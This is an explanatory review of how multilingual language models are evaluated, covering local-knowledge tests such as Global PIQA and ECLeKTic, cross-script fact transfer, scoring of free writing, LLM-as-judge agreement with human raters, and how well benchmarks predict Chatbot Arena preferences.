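*Global PIQA* (2025) combines both approaches and tests everyday knowledge instead of exam knowledge, such as how people prepare a dish or use a household object. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries built it. For one part, speakers of 136 language varieties wrote 100 questions in each variety rather than translating them. These questions have two possible answers, and about 60% of them concern local matters such as food, customs or sayings. The other part has 103 questions chosen to depend as little as possible on culture. People corrected machine translations of these questions into 131 varieties, and each question has four possible answers.

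Even plain questions about objects were hard to translate. The team dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has color words only for red, white and black, so its translator adapted foreign words for blue and yellow.

In tests from 2026, some commercial models averaged more than 90% on both parts. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 82.4% on the translated questions, with 88.1% in European languages but only 60.5% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows the best score any model reached in each of six languages that were difficult even for the strongest models.

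| Language | Translated questions, four options | Local questions, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 33 | 65 |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 37 | 75 |
| Isoko (Nigeria) | 60 | 96 |
| Urhobo (Nigeria) | 66 | 89 |
| Lingala (Central Africa) | 92 | 72 |
| Plateau Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95 | 76 |

Comparing the two columns helps to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to understand the language. At least one model reads Lingala well enough to answer 92% of the translated questions, so the 72% on local questions suggests that models know too little about life where people speak Lingala. The models seem not to understand Ekpeye, since 33% is little better than guessing among four options. Neither conclusion is certain, because the local questions vary in difficulty between languages, and with 100 of them a score of 72% has a margin of error of almost 9 points.

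### Recognising an answer and producing it

All the tests described so far are multiple-choice and therefore discriminative, however much knowledge they require. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random among *m* options, its expected score is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{m}$$

If a model knows 80% of the answers in English and 40% in Yoruba and guesses the rest at random, it would score 85% and 55% on questions with four options, and 90% and 70% with two. The 40-point gap in knowledge shrinks to 30 or 20 points on the test. Real models can often rule out some wrong options, which raises scores further. Lucky guesses are rare on open questions, where the model has to produce the name or date itself.

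Two older tests ask open questions in many languages. For TyDiQA, speakers of 11 languages wrote questions in their own language instead of translating English ones. Most multilingual suites that use TyDiQA, including MEGA, also give the model a passage containing the answer, so GPT-4's result in MEGA measured reading more than knowledge. MKQA has 10,000 questions that people typed into Google in English, each available in 26 languages. A model can answer them without a passage, so MKQA tests knowledge, though of things that English-speaking searchers wanted to know.

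Open questions are also harder to score. When asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, the small open model BLOOM-560M answered South America instead of Antarctica (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Multilinguality*). Both names start with 南 ("south") in Chinese, so the common shortcut of checking only the first token would have counted the answer as right. Tests of recall therefore often use an LLM judge, which makes errors of its own.

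Researchers still fall back on multiple choice for practical reasons. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), a study of facts tied to particular languages, used it because open-ended questions were not available in enough languages.

### Telling ignorance from failed recall

ECLeKTic requires the model to produce the answer, and its design lets researchers estimate how often each cause is responsible. Goldman and colleagues sampled Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views in 2023. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from each article, and annotators checked them and added missing context. For example, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to specify the Israeli version, since a reader in another language would think of a different one. The team then translated the questions into the other 11 languages. The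 dataset has 384 questions in 12 languages, or 4,608 items.

A model passes an item if it answers correctly both in the language of the article and in the language of the item. The overall score is the share of items it passes. The transfer score counts only the facts that it could give in the article's language:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{\text{items right in both languages}}{\text{items right in the article's language}}$$

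The first column of figures below shows the share of facts a model knew in the article's language, calculated by dividing the overall score by the transfer score.

| Model | Right in the article's language | Right in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
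| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 2.8 | 23.5 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro failed about 36% of items because it didn't give the right answer even in the article's language. It failed another 22% although it had answered correctly in that language. Missing knowledge was thus a more common cause of failure than failed transfer between languages. Larger models improved mostly because they had more knowledge. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose only about 7 points from the 14-billion-parameter model to one five times its size, while the overall score kept rising.

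To test for misreading, the team gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the passage that contains the answer. It then got 94.3% of the items right, up from 34.5%, so it could read nearly all of the questions. But a passage can also clear up an ambiguous question, so misreading may be somewhat more common without one. Smaller hints helped less. Naming the article's language raised the score to 41.4%, and giving the article's title in that language raised it to 47.4%.

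The method assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in that language's training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this assumption by controlling the training text. The researchers removed the people and things they would ask about from the Persian text, then continued training a model, so that it could know them only from English. When asked in Persian about facts it had learned in English, the model scored 39.9%, against 26.0% for a model with no way of knowing them, so some knowledge carried over but most did not.

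### The writing system matters more than the language family

In ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts best between languages with the same script. It correctly answered the Indonesian versions of all the German questions it got right, although the two languages are unrelated. For the Portuguese questions it got right, it correctly answered only 23.5% of the Japanese versions. Scores for individual language pairs are unreliable, since only 16 questions come from German articles.

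Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, examined the pattern more systematically with five open-weight reasoning models. They estimated the chance of a correct answer with a linear regression, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{right})=a+bR+cM+\dots$$

*R* is the model's score on the Belebele reading test in the language of the question, and *M* is 1 if that language and the language of the fact share a script. The remaining terms stand for the model, the source of the fact, and whether the two languages are the same or belong to one family. On ECLeKTic, the estimates were *b* = 1.0 and *c* = 0.12. A reading score 10 points higher was associated with a chance of success about 10 points higher, and a shared script added 12 points. On MultiLoKo, another test of local knowledge, a shared script added 13 points.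 Whether the languages were the same or related made no significant further difference.

Names are part of the reason. A model that knows a Serbian monastery from Cyrillic text may not recognise its name in Latin letters. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues put the original name at the start of the model's chain of thought. For Qwen3-235B, this raised accuracy on questions in a different script from 26.1% to 28.6%, compared with a control that had the same opening without the name. Accuracy on questions in the same script stayed at 32.7%. Adding the name closed over a third of the gap, so the rest must have other causes. The team acknowledges that some questions may be ambiguous, because rare names often have no settled spelling in another script.

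### One question, two capitals

Researchers call it factual inconsistency when a model answers the same question differently in different languages. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality*, Llama 2 is asked in Chinese "加拿大的首都在哪里?" ("What is the capital of Canada?") and answers 多伦多 (Toronto).

To find where the error arose, the team used the logit lens, a technique that shows which word the model would produce if it stopped after a given layer of the network. In the middle layers, the most likely word was the English "Ottawa". The error arose in the last layers, where the model turned its result into Chinese. In general, the correct answer emerged between about layers 12 and 28 of Llama 2, and when the final answer was wrong, the wrong word became more likely than the right one after those layers. The model had interpreted the question correctly and retrieved the fact, so this kind of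 error does not come from missing knowledge or misreading.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the last layers with a linear function fitted to examples that the model had answered correctly. On 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. Using Google Translate to translate the questions into English and the answers back lowered accuracy to 53.9% for Llama 2 and 28.0% for BLOOM. Wang and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion and 560 million parameters, so the location of the error may differ in larger ones.

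Models can give inconsistent answers even within one language. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that the encoders mBERT and XLM-R often changed their answers when an English question was rephrased, and did so even more in 45 other languages. If a test compares one English wording with one Chinese wording, some of the differences in answers will therefore come from the wording, not the language.

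Training can address inconsistent answers. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 facts in 12 languages and used reinforcement learning to reward models for consistent answers. Their analysis of the trained models suggests that parts of the network became less specialised in single languages.

### Recovering a fact through another language

A better prompt may help a model recall a fact that it has learned but can't recall in the question's language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested this on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 of the set's languages. The table gives the gain in points over answering directly in the question's language.

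| Instruction to the model | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the question's language | 6 | 7 |
| Translate into English and answer there | 9 | 12 |
| Work out where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 15 | 16 |

The models received no outside information, so they must already have contained the additional facts. The gain on CLIKE also shows that models can have trouble recalling a fact even in a language whose Wikipedia covers it. With the last method, accuracy on ECLeKTic reached 53.1%, slightly above the 51.0% reached when the researchers specified which language to use.

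Reasoning in English usually helps with maths, but it was not the best choice here. This agrees with evidence Mofakhami and colleagues cite that knowledge about a region's culture appears more often in text in the region's own language. The case for reasoning in other languages is therefore better supported for local facts than for questions about customs, where Tam and colleagues found small gains.

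Diskind and colleagues also found that the answers became more consistent between languages than the higher accuracy alone would explain. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models they tested, so its own scores may be biased. But bias towards one model can't explain why all six improved.

### What laboratories report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual tasks among the areas tested, but reports the largest gains in coding, computer use and long office tasks. Scores by language are hard to find for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

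Global-MMLU and INCLUDE are multiple-choice tests, so even their scores by language wouldn't show how often a model would name the right person or date unaided, or whether it fails from ignorance or from poor recall. An average across languages also hides weak ones. If a model scored 94% in 41 of Global-MMLU's languages and 60% in the other, its average would still be 93.2%. On Global PIQA's translated questions, the best commercial model averaged over 90% although its strongest and weakest languages were 68 points apart.

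## How is free writing in many languages judged?

People ask language models to write far more often than they ask them to do maths. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 requests in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian) and used the model Qwen2.5-Max to sort them by type. Writing made up 30% to 45% of requests, depending on the language, and maths 3% to 7%. Translation made up 5% to 6% in the languages other than English. Programming ranged from 6% in German to 17% in Russian.

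These figures are rough. The requests came from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, two platforms set up for research, and their users may not be typical. The sorting model started with five categories and could add its own, so the boundary between "writing" and other requests depends partly on its choices. But writing leads by so much in all six languages that a different sorting would probably not change the order. Two thirds of the benchmarks in the same study have no generative task.

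Free writing is hard to score because there is no single right answer to check a letter or news article against.

### Counting shared words

The oldest method compares the text with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-L, the usual measure for XL-Sum's news summaries, is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Here *m* is the number of words in the reference summary, *n* is the number in the model's summary, and *L* is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, possibly with other words in between. The invented examples below show how much the score depends on the language.

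| Language | Reference | Model's text | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | smoke in the house | smoke from the house | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Turkish | evde duman | evden duman | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Chinese, split at spaces | 学校明天停课 | 明天学校停课 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Chinese, split into words | 学校 明天 停课 | 明天 学校 停课 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The Turkish phrases mean the same as the English ones, but Turkish expresses "in" and "from" with endings, so the same small difference changes half the words. Both Chinese sentences mean that school is cancelled tomorrow. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats each sentence as one long word and gives a perfect paraphrase a score of zero.

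A ROUGE-L of 20 in Turkish and 30 in English doesn't show that the Turkish summaries are worse. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025) also point out in *MuG-Eval* that measures like ROUGE-L need reference texts written by people, which many languages lack.

Measuring overlap with a reference text reliably detects writing in the wrong language or dialect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends keeping chrF, which measures shared character sequences, for this purpose even when a language model does the grading.

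### Can the model use what it wrote?

Song and colleagues avoid references altogether. They have two copies of the same model talk to each other in the language they want to test, and count how often the pair completes a task. Their test has three tasks:

- In Easy Twenty Questions, one copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 candidates and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it.
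- In MCQ Conversation, one copy sees a passage from the Belebele reading test, and the other sees only the question and its four options. The second copy may ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before it picks an option.
- In Code Reconstruction, one copy describes a short Python program in words, and the other rebuilds the program from the description. The task succeeds if the new program passes the original's tests.

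A language identifier checks that the questions and descriptions are in the right language. In the first two tasks the answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe" in English, so only the questioner has to write in the test language. In the third task, a description fails if it copies more than 20 consecutive characters from the program.

The researchers tested eight models in 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources. The table shows success rates in percent for two of them.

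| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, high-resource | GPT-4o, low-resource | Qwen2.5 72B, English | Qwen2.5 72B, high-resource | Qwen2.5 72B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Twenty Questions | 75.7 | 72.6 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 53.9 | 11.0 |
| MCQ Conversation | 85.6 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 36.6 |
| Code Reconstruction | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 84.8 | 87.6 | 49.3 |

The two models are almost equal at Twenty Questions in English, but GPT-4o succeeds four times as often as the other model in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Sinhala. Scores in medium-resource languages, such as Greek and Thai, are much closer to those in high-resource languages than to those in low-resource ones.

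A success rate means the same thing in every language, which is the method's main advantage over ROUGE. However, the test measures whether a text gets its message across, not whether it is well written, so a clumsy question can still get a useful answer. The reader is also a copy of the writer, so it may understand mistakes that would confuse a native speaker. Some failures may come from translation errors, since Google Translate produced the secret words.

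To validate the test, Song and colleagues compared its scores with those on Belebele, Global MMLU and MultiQ, a set of open questions graded by a language model. All the correlations were above 0.75. But Belebele and Global MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so the agreement may only mean that stronger models do better at everything. Comparing the scores with native speakers' ratings of the same models' writing would give better evidence.

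### What people thought of the writing in 2025

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs competitions called shared tasks. Its 2025 task on following instructions in many languages included a test of free writing, rated by people. For this test, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues wrote 100 prompts and adapted them to 20 combinations of language, script and country (*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, 2025). One prompt is to write a news article about the opening of a shopping complex.

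Three of the organisers wrote a few questions by hand. Two language models proposed more in the same style, and the organisers edited them, leaving gaps for local details, as in "Please suggest an idiom in {language}". Four models then produced local versions of each question, a program discarded versions that differed too much from a Google Translate baseline, and native speakers corrected the rest. In the final set, 35 questions call for creative writing, 25 for information, 23 for ideas and 17 for professional texts. Forty-six mention something specific to the country or language.

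No team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers ran well-known models themselves. People rated 16 models' answers to the same 46 questions in ten languages, scoring each of three qualities from 1 to 7. For naturalness, 7 means a native speaker might have written the text, 5 means it has noticeable flaws that don't hinder understanding, and 1 means it is incomprehensible or in the wrong language. Kocmi and colleagues say little about who the raters were. The table gives the averages for seven of the models.

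| Model | Naturalness | Following the instructions | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.94 | 6.24 | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.25 | 6.22 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.65 | 6.17 | 6.09 | 5.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.57 | 6.10 | 5.95 | 5.87 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 5.10 | 5.73 | 5.75 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.82 | 5.56 | 5.26 | 5.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 4.49 | 4.43 | 4.27 |

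Every model scored lowest on naturalness, and the models differed most on it. Even the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged just under 6, roughly halfway between writing with noticeable flaws and native writing. The ten best models lie within 0.26 points of each other, so their exact order means little. The ten include Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters.

The same shared task also had models summarise product and restaurant reviews in 12 languages, and speakers of each language rated the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.51 in German and 5.44 in Japanese. This doesn't show that it summarises better in German, because different people rated each language and the Japanese raters may have been stricter. Comparing models within a language is safer. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.57 and TowerPlus 72B scored only 2.49, although TowerPlus had scored 5.58 in Spanish. Strict rating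 can't explain TowerPlus's low score, because the Egyptian raters gave Gemini a good one. A common fault in the summaries was that they weren't in the language or dialect the prompt asked for.

WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) kept open-ended questions but admitted only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its 24 test languages include several low-data languages that were not in the 2025 writing test, such as Yoruba, Haitian Creole and Bhojpuri. The organisers planned to combine automatic and human evaluation, and to prioritise each team's main entry if money for raters ran short.

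### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge. In the 2025 shared task, 13 models graded the free-writing answers using the same criteria as the human raters. Kocmi and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the human raters in two ways. For every pair of models, they checked whether the judge and the humans agreed on which one writes better overall. For every pair of answers to the same question, they checked whether the judge and the humans agreed on which answer was better, or that the two were equally good.

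| Judge | Agreement on pairs of models | Agreement on pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The best judges ranked the models almost exactly as people did, but on single answers they agreed with people only a little more than half the time. Random guessing would give 0.50 in the first column and 0.33 in the second, where ties are also possible. Rankings agree more closely because a model's overall score averages many answers, so random mistakes largely cancel out. A good judge can therefore help a developer find the better writer of two models, but it is unreliable for comparing two individual answers.

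Averaging can't remove mistakes that all go in the same direction. When GPT-4.1 judged the review summaries, it gave perfect marks to almost everything that several of the models wrote. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes rank models well by reacting to superficial features of the text instead of the qualities they were instructed to judge.

Mofakhami and colleagues reused the 2025 prompts with GPT-4.1 as the only judge, added accuracy as a fourth quality, and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. Their model with 3.35 billion parameters scored 85.8 in languages other than English. If the conversion was linear, that is about 6.1 on the original scale, as high as people had rated GPT-4.1's answers. The languages and criteria differed, but such a small model is unlikely to write as well as GPT-4.1, so the judge probably scored more generously than the human raters. The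 small model's half-point lead over its counterpart that reasoned in English is much too small to show which writes better.

### Agreement by language

How well judges agree with people depends on what the judges have to decide. In *To Lie or Not to Lie? (2026)*, three judges only had to say whether a model had complied with a request to write misinformation or refused. They agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often and less consistently in Igbo.

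Judging the quality of writing is harder than judging its grammar. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested models that write Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Three small judge models gave grammar marks similar to those of native speakers, but their marks for language quality had a correlation of 0.16 with the speakers' marks, which was not statistically significant. When the same judges compared answers instead of marking them, they ranked the models in the opposite order to the speakers. The judges were trained mostly on Russian and English, so stronger judges may do better.

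*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.46 between model judges and people on single items. One prompting method produced both the highest correlation (0.46 with Gemma as judge) and the lowest (0.22 with Aya) on a set of translations involving African languages. These translations were the study's only non-English items with human ratings, so its results for summaries and question answering in low-resource languages are based only on the model judges' ratings.

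Percentage agreement can also mislead. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) compared answers from two speech models with those from a baseline system in eight languages. The judge agreed with native speakers' preferences 75.6% of the time for one speech model and 52.4% for the other. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.19 for both, so the judge was hardly better than chance in either case. Chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement for the first model, probably because one side won most of the comparisons.

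Kappa can mislead too. Fu and Liu (2025, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*) gave five judges the same correct answers in up to 25 languages and asked whether each answer was correct. A reliable judge would accept them all. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers to MGSM problems, and Aya Expanse accepted 56%. Fu and Liu measured whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language using Fleiss' kappa, which Son and colleagues had used for maths, and found an average of about 0.3. They conclude that such judges are not yet reliable.

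That average is low partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when a judge accepts almost every answer. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on the reading test XQuAD, so chance agreement was already about 95%. Its kappa was only 0.14, although its verdicts agreed about 96% of the time. On summaries, GPT-4o had a much higher kappa, 0.54, but its verdicts agreed only about 79% of the time. The acceptance rates are better evidence of a problem than the low average, as is the finding that judges were less consistent in low-resource languages. The study didn't test how well judges recognise bad answers, because it included none.

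Judging only English text avoids relying on a judge model in languages it handles poorly. *M-GATE* (2026) has models translate English texts into another language and back, and three judge models compare the result with the original. Their average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score from three people, and agreement was no weaker for low-resource languages. But like the translation chains of Skorobogat and colleagues, the method can miss clumsy wording in the other language.

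Researchers often don't check model judges in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human judgments or known right answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One paper built a judge for conversations in five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Three papers had judges grade low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba, without any such check. Ten used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. The review also cites Hada and colleagues (2024), who found that when GPT-4 and people disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give higher marks, especially in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. Inflated marks in these languages would make the gap in writing quality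 between languages look smaller than it is.

### Do test scores predict what users prefer?

If a test that is easy to score ranked models as users do, developers could use it instead of judging free writing. Wu and colleagues examined this with 30 open models, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into Elo ratings, in which the expected result between two models depends on the difference in their ratings. The researchers compared how the models ranked by these ratings on 30 December 2024, in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, with how they ranked on eight tests.

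They measured agreement with Spearman's rho. It compares only the positions of the models, not their scores:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two positions of model *i*. Suppose a test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and users rank them B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place, so the sum of the squared differences is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

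| Test | What it tests | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | school maths | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag | likely endings of a scene | – | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| XNLI | relation between sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
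| Global MMLU | exam knowledge | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| MMLU, Google Translate | exam knowledge | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| XQuAD | answers from a passage | 0.11 | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Wu and colleagues argue that MGSM and ARC have high values because reasoning depends little on the language and suffers less from poor translation. In Chinese, the locally written CMMLU reached 0.68, while the machine-translated MMLU reached 0.47. They conclude that translated tests are not enough.

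The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but thin. With 30 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for a rho of 0.68 and roughly 0.14 to 0.71 for a rho of 0.47. Both values come from the same models, so the difference between them is somewhat more certain than the overlap suggests, but it was measured in only one language. Translation quality explains little of the rest of the table. Google Translate also produced the translated versions of ARC and HellaSwag, which agree well with the votes, and Global MMLU, which had human translators, did only 0.00 to 0.03 better than the machine-translated MMLU.

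The low values for XQuAD may come from its scoring, which Zhang and colleagues found depends heavily on the form of the answer. A model that users like for its full answers can score badly on such a test.

High values don't necessarily mean that a test measures skill in the language, because the 30 models differ widely in general strength. In French, their ratings run from 852 for Google's Gemma 2B to 1,200 for Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B, a difference at which the stronger model should win about 88% of the votes. Almost any sensible test, whether in French or English, would put these two in the right order.

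In the published ratings, the rho between Chinese and French users' rankings of the 30 models is 0.85, the same as between Chinese users' votes and Chinese MGSM. The votes of French speakers, who saw no Chinese, predict Chinese users' preferences as well as a maths test in Chinese does. Most of what MGSM predicts in this study could therefore be general strength across languages. That fits the near-zero agreement that Skorobogat and colleagues found among models of similar strength.

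The five languages in the study all have plenty of training text, so a model that writes well in one usually writes fairly well in the others. The maths scores may predict much less about writing in Hausa or Telugu, where models differ more in how well they know the language. Ranking models by votes in such languages would also require many more visitors than those languages usually attract.

A model can also be good at maths and bad at writing. M-Thinker-7B was trained to reason in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, with rewards for solving maths problems. In tests by Mofakhami and colleagues, it scored 32.6 on the non-English parts of PolyMath, excluding the easiest level, while their own small model scored 11.1. On the non-English free-writing prompts from WMT, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, M-Thinker scored 30.0 and the small model 85.8. That difference is far too large to be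 explained by errors in judging. M-Thinker scored 90.7 on the same prompts in English, so its weakness in writing was limited to the other languages, where it had either lost the ability or never had it.
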